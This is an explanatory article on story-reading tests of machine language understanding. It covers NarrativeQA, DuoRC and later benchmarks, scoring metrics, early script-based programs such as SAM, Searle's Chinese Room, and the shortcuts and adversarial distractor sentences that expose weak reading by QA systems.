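# Story-reading tests of language understanding: what NarrativeQA, DuoRC and their successors measure

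## What does a story-reading test ask a system to do?

In a story-reading test, a system is given a narrative, from a children's tale of 200 words to a whole novel, and must answer questions about it. This is a kind of reading comprehension test. Teachers have long used such tests with children, and researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, use them to judge how well a machine understands what it reads. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, trace the practice back to QUALM, a 1977 program that answered questions for two story-understanding systems.

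The best-known test of this kind is NarrativeQA, which Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) presented in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*. One of its questions, about the film *Ghostbusters II*, is "How is Oscar related to Dana?", and the expected answer is "her son". In the summary setting, a system receives a plot summary of about 650 words, which says that Dana Barrett "has had a son, Oscar". In the full-story setting, it receives the film script, where the relevant scene doesn't state the relationship. Dana sets the brakes on a buggy, and a man named Frank leans over it, greets the nine-month-old boy inside as Oscar and tells her, "That's a good-looking kid you got there, Ms. Barrett." No sentence in the scene contains both names, so a program can't find the answer by searching for one. It has to work out that "Ms. Barrett" is Dana and that "kid you got" here means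 her own child, which people do without noticing.

### The parts of a test

A story-reading test gives a system a passage, which may be a paragraph, a plot summary or a whole book, and a question to answer from it. Each question has at least one reference answer, which a person (or, in some recent tests, a language model) wrote beforehand and which is treated as correct. Many tests have several reference answers per question because people word the same fact differently; NarrativeQA has two. Marking compares the system's answer with the reference answers, and the same answer can get anything from zero to full marks under different marking rules.

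Tests differ in how a system may answer, and multiple choice is the easiest form to mark. QuALITY, a test on long articles and stories, uses this format. *L-Eval* (2023) reproduces a QuALITY question about why a character named Syme accepted a mission with another named Tate. The options are that Syme needed a way back to Earth, expected a reward (the correct answer), respected Tate, or had no plan for life. The score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and blind guessing among four options earns 25% on average. The weakness of multiple choice is that the system only has to recognise the right answer among the options.

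In a fill-the-blank or cloze test, the question is a sentence with a word missing. The Children's Book Test shows twenty sentences from a children's book and then the next sentence with a gap, which the system fills from a list of candidates. A program can generate such questions in bulk, and the test has 687,000 passages from only 108 books. But a system can often fill the gap using little more than the sentences around it. Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) consider this the format's main fault for stories in *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments*.

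In other tests, the system has to copy a span, an unbroken run of words in the passage. Zeng and colleagues give the example "What causes precipitation to fall?", with a passage about water vapour that "falls under gravity"; the system has to mark the word "gravity". Many older systems could answer only in this way, since they produced just a starting point and an end point in the text. Copying spans rules out much of what one might ask about a story. In NarrativeQA, only 44% of the reference answers appear word for word in the summaries, and 30% in the full stories.

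NarrativeQA asks for free answers, which the system writes in its own words. So does DuoRC, a test on film plots by Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues (2018). DuoRC's question writers copied 70% of the answers from the plot and wrote the rest themselves. Free answers limit the questions least and are the hardest to mark.

Of the 57 tests that Zeng and colleagues examined, 29 fell under more than one of these forms. NarrativeQA also has a version with options, in which the system ranks the thirty or so answers to all the questions about one story. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/*r* across questions, where *r* is the rank of the correct answer. A correct answer ranked first earns 1 and one ranked second earns ½. Ranking at random averages 0.133.

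### When the text is too long

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a text usually has somewhat more tokens than words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. NarrativeQA's full stories average about 60,000 tokens and the longest has 430,000, far more than the neural networks of 2017 could process. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models released in 2024 or 2025 on whole novels. Their context windows ranged from 32,000 tokens to one million. Many novels fit into the largest window, but hardly any fit into the smallest.

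When a story is too long for a system's input window, the usual approach is to retrieve relevant parts and read only those. Kočiský and colleagues cut each story into 200-word chunks and measured how similar each chunk's wording was to the question's, giving rare words more weight than common ones. They put the one to twenty most similar chunks back into story order and gave them to the reading system as a short passage. Du and colleagues used a newer version with 512-token chunks, in which a neural network compared meaning as well as wording and the model received the best three chunks. In another variant, the model wrote up to eight successive search queries of its own before answering.

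A retrieve-then-read system cannot answer from a chunk that the search missed. The question about Oscar gives the search two names and the word "related". Names of main characters recur throughout a script, and nobody in the buggy scene uses the word "related". Du and colleagues gave twelve models of very different strength the same three chunks, and the models scored between 43.5% and 52.3%. Of the questions that every model missed this way, 72.6% were answered correctly by at least one model once it could search repeatedly. A poor retrieve-then-read result may therefore reflect a failure of search and be weak evidence of how well the model reads.

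### Scoring a free answer

Exact match is the strictest rule. An answer earns 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and the test's score is the average over all questions. *SQuAD* (2016), a test on Wikipedia paragraphs, set the common convention of ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Under exact match, the answer "Oscar is her son" earns 0 if the reference is "her son".

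F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (P), the share of the system's words that are also in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that the system produced:

P = shared words ÷ words in the system's answer

R = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The answer "Oscar is her son" shares the words "her" and "son" with the reference answer. Precision is 2/4 = 0.5, recall is 2/2 = 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. The two extra words are harmless, but they lower the score by a third.

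ROUGE-L also takes account of word order. Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed it for marking automatic summaries. It replaces the count of shared words with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed:

P = LCS ÷ words in the system's answer

R = LCS ÷ words in the reference answer

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (R + β² × P)

The number β sets how much recall counts. With β = 1 the formula is that of F1, and "Oscar is her son" again scores 0.67, because the words "her son" appear in the same order in the answer and the reference. With a very large β, which Lin reports for a series of summarisation contests, only recall counts and the same answer scores 1. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" share the same three words with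 it, so F1 is the same for both. ROUGE-L with β = 1 also depends on word order, so it is 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second, which reverses who killed whom.

Where a question has several reference answers, both scores take the best match, but a correct answer can still score low if it shares few words with any of them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) quotes a NarrativeQA question, "Who is Mark Hunter?", whose two references are "A loner and outsider student with a radio station" and "He is a high school student in Phoenix". Without the articles, each has seven words, and the only one they share is "student". Scoring one against the other gives an F1 of 1/7, or 0.14, although both are correct. The Oscar item has the same problem, since the correct answer "Dana is his mother" earns 0 and the wrong answer "her brother" earns 0.5.

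Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025), in *LiteraryQA*, found that scores of the ROUGE-L family agree poorly with human judgement, though work as recent as *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) still uses ROUGE-L for NarrativeQA. The main alternative is a judge, a language model that marks another system's answers. In *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024), the judge receives the question, the reference answer and an answer "suggested by a student", and has to reply yes or no.

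### Baseline, oracle and human score

A score means little unless we know what a system could get without reading and what a careful reader would get. Kočiský and colleagues report both for NarrativeQA's summary setting, along with a theoretical ceiling. All figures below are ROUGE-L scores on the test questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

A no-passage baseline is a system that sees only the question. NarrativeQA's was a small neural network that had learned from other questions and answers what sort of reply a question tends to get. It scored 13. The paper's best system given the summary, which copied a span of text from it, scored 36, so about a third of that score was attainable without reading the summary. For today's language models, this condition is called closed-book, and the model gets only the question or the title. It is a different kind of check because the model's training data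 may have included the book.

The oracle is a procedure that uses the reference answer to pick the most similar span of the summary. A real system can't see the reference answer, so the oracle's score shows the most that copying could achieve. That score was 60. Even a perfect copier would lose 40 points, because so many answers do not appear word for word in the summary.

The human score of 57 came from marking one person's answer against another's. It is this low because people phrase correct answers differently, not because they get four in ten questions wrong. The oracle scores higher because it has access to the expected phrasing. The comparison also slightly favours the systems, since their answers could match either of two references and the human answers only one. Human scores depend on how they are measured. *SQuAD* reported human F1 of 86.8 on its test questions and 90.5 on a second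 set, and attributed the mismatches mostly to inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". *NewsQA* (2016) used another procedure to measure human F1 on *SQuAD* and reported 80.7. A system that "passes human level" on this kind of test has exceeded a score measured in ways like these.

### The main tests

The passages have grown roughly a thousandfold since 2013. The 660 children's stories in MCTest, an early test, are 150 to 300 words long, according to *Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering* (2020). Story Cloze, from 2016, asks for the right ending to a very short story. FairytaleQA also uses children's stories, but its questions were written by experts and cover characters, settings, feelings and causes, according to *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026). Later tests mostly use whole books. Du and colleagues report a median book length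 of under 200,000 tokens for NovelQA and 228,000 for their own SagaScale. NoCha pairs a true claim about a recent novel with a nearly identical false one and asks the system to judge whether each is true. LiteraryQA is a cleaned-up subset of NarrativeQA that keeps only the literary works.

| Test | Year | Kind of text | Length of passage | Answer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 2013 | Children's stories | 150–300 words | Choice among options |
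| Children's Book Test | 2016 | Extracts from children's books | 20 sentences | Fill a blank from a list |
| Story Cloze | 2016 | Very short everyday stories | A few sentences | Choice of ending |
| NarrativeQA | 2017 | Books and film scripts, with plot summaries | Summary about 650 words; full story about 60,000 tokens on average | Free answer |
| DuoRC | 2018 | Two plot descriptions of each film | 580 and 926 words on average | Copied span or free answer |
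| FairytaleQA | 2022 | Children's stories | One story | Free answer |
| QuALITY | 2022 | Long articles and stories | Several thousand words | Choice among four options |
| NoCha | 2024 | 67 recent English-language novels | Whole novel | True or false |
| NovelQA | 2025 | Novels | Median below 200,000 tokens | Choice among options or free answer |
| LiteraryQA | 2025 | Literary works from NarrativeQA | Whole work | Free answer |
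| SagaScale | 2026 | 77 English and 26 Chinese novels | Average above 250,000 tokens (English) and 320,000 (Chinese) | Free answer |

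## Why are stories used to test understanding?

Stories follow characters who want things and act to get them, and one event leads to another. Sang and colleagues contrast stories with expository texts, which explain a topic by setting out concepts and arguments. Readers of a story use their general knowledge of the world to fill in many of the links between aims, actions and outcomes, so a question about such a link tests more than the ability to find a sentence in the text.

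Charniak (1972) studied how people answer questions of this kind in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*. In one of his examples, Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and says, "Those paints make your picture look funny." Most people would explain her remark by saying she hopes Jack will give up the paints, although this is not stated in the text. Marvin Minsky gives a similar example in "Understanding Words", from his book *The Society of Mind*. Mary has an invitation to Jack's party and wonders if he would like a kite. Readers conclude that it is a birthday party and that the kite would be a present, although neither a birthday nor a gift is mentioned.

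Such additions seem to become part of what people remember. *Text Understanding* (Young, 1978), a survey of research, describes experiments in which the psychologist Walter Kintsch compared readers' memory of what a text stated with their memory of what it only implied. Kintsch found some difference immediately after reading, but none after twenty minutes.

Choosing a story does not guarantee good questions, though. Kočiský and colleagues point out that in earlier tests on natural text, a single sentence was enough to answer most questions. They blame the method, since people who write questions with the text in front of them tend to ask about one spot in it. Even in NarrativeQA, only 9% of a sample of 300 questions asked for a reason, while 31% asked for a person. (A question about a person can also depend on an unstated link, so the 9% understates how often causes matter.)

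### Self-contained texts, school tests and ready-made summaries

Fiction is also largely self-contained. A reader who has never seen the word "muggle" can learn what it means from the Harry Potter books alone, and Kočiský and colleagues consider this ability to form new concepts from a text a crucial part of reading comprehension. *Problems in question answering* (Lehnert, 1984) lists early programs that dealt with technical subjects, answering questions about moon rocks or helping doctors diagnose diseases. Such subjects make it harder to separate language from expertise, because a person who fails a question about moon rocks may have understood every word but know no geology.

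This argument is in tension with the previous one, because a story can't contain everything readers need if they have to add birthdays and presents from memory. The two are compatible only if "self-contained" covers particular facts, such as who Mary and Jack are, but not everyday knowledge, such as what people take to parties. A story-reading test still depends on a great deal of ordinary knowledge, though not on specialist knowledge. If the book is famous, a language model may know even the particular facts from its training data.

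The third argument is that schools test children in the same way. Vanderwende took this literally in *Answering and Questioning for Machine Reading*, which studied how a language-processing component could help answer questions in an elementary school reader. Teachers know roughly how children read, so they can infer that a child who answers correctly has probably followed the story. The analogy is imperfect because a program may reach the same answer in a way no child could, such as by comparing the question with every sentence in the book.

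Stories are also practical to use because Wikipedia has plot summaries of many books and films, generally written by readers or viewers. Kočiský and colleagues matched stories with summaries by title and had people check the matches, which left 1,567 stories. The shortage of summaries kept the number down. Question writers then had to read only a summary of a page or two per story. Sang and colleagues note that writing good questions about a long story usually requires reading all of it, which is why most other tests of the time used short stories or extracts. Relying on summaries, however, limits the questions to what the summary writer thought worth mentioning.

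### Scripts and the restaurant story

Researchers were testing programs with stories some years before QUALM (1977). *Infants in Children Stories* (1972), an MIT memo that built on Charniak's work, defined understanding as the ability to answer questions about the story. The hard part was giving a program the knowledge that Charniak's examples require.

In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) proposed storing knowledge of routine situations as scripts. A script lists the events people expect in a situation, along with its roles and objects. The restaurant script has a customer, a waiter, a menu and a bill, and its events run from arriving to leaving. For situations without a routine, Schank and Abelson proposed a more general kind of knowledge called plans. Their group at Yale built SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program that used scripts.

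Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* describes how the program SAM answered questions about stories. In one story, John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. He orders lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. SAM answered "John" when asked who paid the bill and "Probably" when asked if John enjoyed the lobster, although the story mentions no bill and never says that John ate.

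SAM matched each sentence of the story to an event in the script and filled the gaps with the events in between. This formed a causal chain in which each state made the next action possible and each action produced the next state. To say what happened when John ate the lobster, SAM found that event in the chain and reported what followed, up to the next event mentioned in the story.

To answer questions about reasons, SAM used a small hierarchy of goals. Eating was at the top, the main steps (going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving) were below it, and minor acts such as getting a menu were at the bottom. SAM gave eating as the reason for any main step before the meal. For paying, which comes after the meal, it gave the next step, leaving. For a minor act it gave the next main step, so it explained that the hostess gave John a menu "so John could order".

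Lehnert was also interested in what makes an answer natural. "No" is a correct answer to "Did the waiter give John a menu?", but people would add that the hostess did, and SAM could too. Its script included the customer being given a menu as a fixed event, but the person who did it could vary, so the program treated the question as being about the person. Lehnert calls this rule "variation over expectation". She contrasts it with step-by-step deduction from the facts that a customer gets a menu once, from one person, and that the hostess is not the waiter. This deduction yields "No" but doesn't indicate what to add.

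Lehnert's argument for question answering as a test grew out of this work. She later wrote that because one can devise a question about any aspect of a text, answering questions is the strongest possible demonstration of understanding. This argument applies to the whole range of possible questions, but a real test contains only some of them. With SAM, the same research group also supplied the program, the script and the stories.

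### Why hand-written knowledge did not scale

In 1975 SAM had three regular scripts, for riding a bus, riding the subway and eating in a restaurant. The restaurant script alone took up about 64,000 characters, and it didn't cover fast food. Bower (1979), describing Schank and Abelson's theory, writes that each person acquires hundreds of scripts, such as those for visiting a dentist or asking for directions, along with personal variations. On that account, somebody would have had to write hundreds more scripts to give SAM the knowledge one person has.

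A bigger problem than size was that scripts describe ordinary events, while stories are usually about something unusual. In one of Lehnert's examples, John's chair collapses in a restaurant, he breaks his wrist and he sues. To explain the lawsuit, a program must identify the collapse as important and connect it to the suit, but the restaurant script contains neither event. Even identifying which events are important is difficult, since smoke coming from a wall is alarming but smoke from a steak house's barbecue pit is not. Lehnert wrote that such problems were "far from resolved".

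A program with plenty of knowledge would also have to find the right piece in time. In *Demons*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky discusses the phrase "take it back" in a story about a birthday kite. The phrase could mean taking the kite from Jack or returning it to the shop. To choose, the listener has to find one piece of knowledge about presents among everything they know, and Minsky credits Charniak with asking how a phrase could bring that knowledge to mind.

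Charniak worked on these problems for nearly twenty years. In Brown CS News' *The Nature Of Life, The Nature Of Thinking* (2022), he recalls that his generation had rejected machine learning because people are smarter than computers, so people should teach computers what they know. He still thought this a good argument and found it hard to say where it fails. To illustrate the difficulty, he describes a man who looks out of the window and says that it must have rained, and whose wife replies that she turned on the lawn sprinkler. A reader has to work out that the man noticed wet ground, guessed the cause and was wrong. Neither Charniak nor anyone else could get a program to do this reliably. "I just gave up!" he says of the period around 1990, when he turned to statistical methods that learn from large amounts of text. In Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011), he called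 the earlier belief that computational linguistics rests on logic a "false track".

Mueller (1999) writes in *Prospects for in-depth story understanding by computer* that research interest shifted in the 1990s from story understanding to easier problems, such as extracting facts from documents and working out which sense of a word is meant. Since researchers had made progress on those problems, he proposed a return to stories.

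### MCTest and bAbI

Researchers returned to testing systems with questions about stories in the 2010s. MCTest, which Matthew Richardson and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2013, has 2,640 questions, four for each story. Crowd workers wrote the stories at a level that a seven-year-old could follow. The stories are fictional, so the answers normally appear nowhere else. With SAM, the same people had chosen the stories and written the knowledge, whereas MCTest let any research group run its own system on questions that somebody else had written and compare scores. Kočiský and colleagues consider its small size its main limitation, because it makes MCTest more useful for evaluating a system than for training one.

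The bAbI tasks, which Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook published in 2015, solved the problem of size by having a program write the stories. The program simulates a small world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. In a typical story, Mary picks up the milk and walks to the office, and the question is where the milk is. Each of the twenty tasks isolates one skill, such as following an object through several events, counting or simple deduction, so a failure points to a particular skill. But the sentences come from a narrow set of patterns, which a system can learn without being able to read anything else. Kočiský and colleagues call the tasks "not overly naturalistic". The later tests on real books and films were meant to combine size with natural language.

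### The Chinese Room

All of these tests assume that correct answers are evidence of understanding. The best-known argument against that assumption, Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), was a response to the Yale programs. Searle retells two restaurant stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. In the other, the hamburger pleases him and he leaves a large tip. Asked if the man ate the hamburger, people say no to the first story and yes to the second, and Schank's programs could do the same. Searle argues against strong AI, the claim that such a program literally understands the story and that its workings explain how people understand stories. He doesn't object to weak AI, which uses such programs as tools for studying the mind.

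Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. They call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and the rules "the program", but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules and hands back symbols that Chinese readers can't tell from a native speaker's answers. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands none of the Chinese.

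Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Much of the dispute concerns who or what would have to do the understanding. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part, like the processor in a computer, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and notes. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Several philosophers reject this answer, arguing that the program could give rise to a second mind in the same head, and that the man's ignorance would not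 show that this mind lacks understanding. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, compared the two to Jekyll and Hyde in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). Searle replies that the only reason to believe in the second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They would connect it to cameras and limbs so that it could learn what words refer to, as a child does. Searle answers that the man in the room could receive the camera's signals as yet more symbols that mean nothing to him. He adds that the reply's supporters have conceded his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough. Another reply is that a computer could simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man doing this by opening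 and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

The other minds reply bears most directly on tests. We judge that other people understand from what they say and do, so it seems inconsistent to refuse a computer the same credit. Searle responds that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, and that computation can occur without it. His response doesn't tell an examiner how to proceed. In practice we give people credit partly because we know they resemble us, and Searle himself says we would withdraw it from a lifelike robot once we learned a formal program produced its behaviour.

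Searle assumes the program answers perfectly, so no question, however difficult, could distinguish the room from a Chinese speaker. If he is right, no score on a story-reading test can prove understanding in his sense. He says his argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's programs, so it applies equally to today's language models. However, it doesn't imply that computers will do badly on tests, and wrong answers are still informative. Whether or not Searle is right, a program that says the first man ate his burnt hamburger has not followed the story.

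The argument also leaves mostly open how much evidence a particular test provides. The philosopher David Cole, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant. Searle's conclusion is meant to cover unrestricted conversation, where the answers would express memories and opinions that are not Searle's own. One can reject Cole's view that these memories and opinions might belong to another mind and still accept that answering a broad range of questions is better evidence of ability than answering a narrow one.

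### Objections to stories as a test bed

Even people who accept question answering as a test may object to using stories, because stories follow conventions. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) describes a program that the linguist Joseph Grimes wrote around 1960. The program picked events at random from the folklorist Vladimir Propp's list of 31 standard events in folktales, such as the hero leaving home or the villain's defeat, then put them in the usual order and filled in ready-made sentences. If a program can produce a passable fairy tale this way, another might guess much of one without reading it.

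Defenders of stories can answer that conventions predict the kind of event but seldom the particulars. A reader may expect the villain to lose but still has to read the story to learn who defeats him, and how. Sang and colleagues also stress that authors invent their plots, so events need not unfold as they usually do in the real world. Knowing the conventions is also arguably part of reading well. *How Children Understand Stories* (Stein, 1978) uses a "story grammar", a description of the parts of a story, to account for children's comprehension. Testing a system without the passage can at least check the objection. NarrativeQA's small network did poorly without the summary, but a modern model has learned far more plots and might guess much better, so each new system needs its own check.

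The second objection is that stories draw on a shared culture. SAM's builders described their scripts as what middle-class Americans commonly understand, and Bower calls scripts "cultural stereotypes". In Lehnert's lobster story, the large tip suggests that John was satisfied. A reader from a country without tipping might miss this and still read well, so a wrong answer may reflect an unfamiliar custom.

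The usual defence of questions that need background knowledge is that using it is the ability under test. Lehnert points out that someone who has never seen a football game will not fully understand a story about one. This is a good reason to include such questions, but a wrong answer could still come from either misreading the story or lacking the knowledge, and the argument doesn't justify measuring everyone by one country's customs. Stories from several cultures would help, and SagaScale goes some way towards this by including Chinese as well as English novels.

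Finally, people also read contracts, manuals and scientific papers, which make different demands on them than stories do. Young reports that Kintsch's readers needed significantly more time for argumentative texts than for descriptive ones. Stories are still partly representative, since Liu and colleagues find narrative in journalism, law, medicine, politics and everyday conversation as well as in literature. A doctor who takes a patient's history and a court that hears a witness both have to establish who did what, in which order and why. But that is only the narrative part of their work. Good results on novels are weak evidence that a system can follow a legal argument or a proof, so researchers have to test those abilities separately.

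## How can a system answer correctly without understanding the passage?

Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups found that systems could score well on reading comprehension tests by taking shortcuts, such as looking only for the sentence that most resembles the question. People take shortcuts too. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023), a study of language proficiency tests, uses the term "zero comprehension" for cases where general knowledge is enough to answer without reading the passage. Machines also usually train on thousands of questions from the same test, so they can pick up regularities that no human candidate would notice.

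### Word overlap

Word overlap is the share of a question's content words that also appear in the part of the passage holding the answer. To compute it for one sentence:

1. Drop words such as "the", "did" and "on" from the question.
2. Reduce the remaining words to their stems, so that "occur" and "occurred" count as the same word.
3. Count how many of these stems appear in the sentence, and divide by the number of stems in the question.

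Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, discuss the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" It has six content words: building, activity, occur, St., Kazimierz and church. The answer, 1688–1692, is in brackets after the church's name in a list of buildings. The sentence with that list contains three of the six words, an overlap of 0.5. An earlier sentence, about building activity in "palaces and churches", contains four and scores 0.67, but it doesn't give the answer. Some versions of the measure also count words with related meanings, such as "revolver" for "handgun". Saha and colleagues used one to pick out relevant sentences in DuoRC's film plots.

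Questions written with the passage in view naturally share many words with it, because the easiest way to ask about a fact is to reuse the words that state it. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, provide data for a rough check. For each question, they found the sentence that shared the most words with it and looked for the correct answer there.

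| Test | What the question writers worked from | Sentences per passage | Answer is in the most similar sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage | 5 | 76% |
| NarrativeQA, summary setting | The passage | 28 | 53% |
| NewsQA | A headline | 30 | 46% |
| TriviaQA | No text (quiz questions) | 29 | 21% |
| MS MARCO | No text (search-engine queries) | 32 | 19% |

SQuAD's figure is hard to compare with the others because its passages are so short. The other four tests have passages of similar length to one another. The sentence most similar to the question contained the answer for about half of the questions in NarrativeQA, but only a fifth in TriviaQA and MS MARCO, whose questions existed before anyone chose a passage. NewsQA fits this pattern less well because its question writers did not see the article, but they saw the headline, which probably shares many words with the story. One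 way to reduce this overlap is to have people write questions from one text and make systems answer from another, as DuoRC does.

### One sentence is often enough

The CNN/Daily Mail test uses news articles that their publishers had summarised in bullet points. A program removes a name from a bullet point, and the system has to find the missing name in the article. The program replaces all names with numbered markers, so knowing about the people in the news doesn't help. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, sorted 100 of the questions by hand. In 13, the same words surrounded the gap and the answer in the article. In another 41, a single sentence of the article paraphrased the bullet point, and in 19 a partial clue, such as a shared word, was enough. Only two required information from several sentences. The remaining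 25 were unclear, too hard for people, or spoiled by the program's mistakes about which words referred to the same person.

The sample had only 100 questions, so the true share that need several sentences could be a few times higher than 2%, but it would still be low. Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple classifier that ranked names by features such as how often each occurred and whether the words next to it matched those next to the gap. It answered 67.9% of the CNN questions correctly, more than any of the neural networks in the paper that introduced the test. Their own neural network reached 73.6%, close to the highest score they thought possible, because a quarter of the questions were faulty or unclear.

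Weissenborn and colleagues tested a simple rule for answering SQuAD questions, which is to choose a phrase of the right type (a time if the question begins with "When") that has many of the question's words nearby. Their first system applied the rule to every phrase of up to ten words, ignoring word order almost entirely, and had an F1 of 56.2. Their second system, FastQA, was a neural network that read the passage in order. An early version that processed the passage without information about the question scored 58.2. Marking the passage words that also occurred in the question raised the score to 71.8. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test questions, while the best earlier single system, which was more complicated, scored 77.9.

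They then checked by hand whether FastQA's answers fitted the rule. Of 50 correct answers, 44 did, but this is weak evidence that FastQA followed the rule, because someone who understood the passage would often choose the same phrase. The mistakes are stronger evidence, since Weissenborn and colleagues attributed 35 of 55 to plain use of the rule. For example, when asked which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism, FastQA answered "Tibetan", which appeared beside "Buddhism" in the passage. The correct answer was Taoism.

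Sugawara and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in twelve tests, including MCTest and NarrativeQA's summary setting. They cut each question to its first two words, such as "When did", and ran an existing system on it. They called a question easy if the system still scored above zero or if the answer was in the passage sentence most similar to the question, and hard otherwise. Only 16% of SQuAD's questions were hard, compared with 28% of NarrativeQA's and 62% of MCTest's. On the hard questions, the system's F1 on SQuAD fell from 77.2 to 45.2, but its ROUGE-L on NarrativeQA fell only from 43.7 to 39.6. On MCTest its accuracy was 4.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the hard set leaves out every question the system got right from two words. The hard set therefore consists largely of questions on which this system tends to fail, so the drops exaggerate how much the shortcuts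 matter.

Their hand analysis doesn't depend on the system's score in this way. They took 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each test and labelled the skills each question required, without knowing which set it came from. In ten of the twelve tests, the hard questions more often required background knowledge, and in ten they more often required several sentences. For NarrativeQA, 29% of the easy questions and 47% of the hard ones required several sentences. But matching words was enough to answer 43% of the hard ones, so a question that both of their filters class as hard can still be simple.

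Choosing harder texts would not necessarily make the questions harder. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues had people write questions about passages from seven kinds of source. A passage's source, length and readability did not significantly affect how difficult its questions were.

### Adding a misleading sentence

Matching words works as long as only one sentence in the passage resembles the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, therefore added a second such sentence to SQuAD's paragraphs. They constructed it in four steps:

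1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. The program picks a false answer of the same grammatical type as the correct one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It turns the new question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
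4. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and others reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems by ending each paragraph with an added sentence that did not change the correct answer to the question. In the harshest version, they tried up to five such sentences per question and kept the one that hurt the system's answer most. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With one sentence chosen at random, the average was 46.6. People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random sentence and to 79.5 in the harshest version, partly because somebody is likely to make a mistake when there are several attempts at each question.

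Jia and Liang examined four of the systems closely. When the added sentence turned a system's correct answer into a wrong one, the system had copied the wrong answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most of their errors had another cause.

Exact word overlap doesn't fully explain the failures. One question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and in the passage, John Elway won that game at age 38. The added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A leading system switched its answer to Jeff Dean, even though the added sentence shares only two of the question's six content words and the sentence about Elway shares four. Neural networks represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways, so the system may have treated 37 as nearly the same as 38 and "Champ" as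 nearly the same as "Super".

Jia and Liang also retrained one of the systems on paragraphs with added sentences. Its F1 on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they used different false answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers, and was hardly better at telling a relevant sentence from a similar one.

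### Withholding the question or the passage

NarrativeQA's creators measured what a system could score without the summary. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran a similar question-only baseline on several earlier tests and added a passage-only baseline, in which they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. For the question-only baseline, they replaced the passage with a random one or, where the system had to choose its answer from the passage, with gibberish that contained the possible answers. The figures below are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tests.

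| Test | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, missing common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test offers ten candidates for each gap, so random guessing would score 10%. The question-only system did far better, partly because the question is a sentence from the story. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, the story didn't help. A weaker system got 52.5% of the verbs right with the story and 55.7% without it, and the result was similar for prepositions. The grammar and meaning of one sentence are often enough to fill such a gap.

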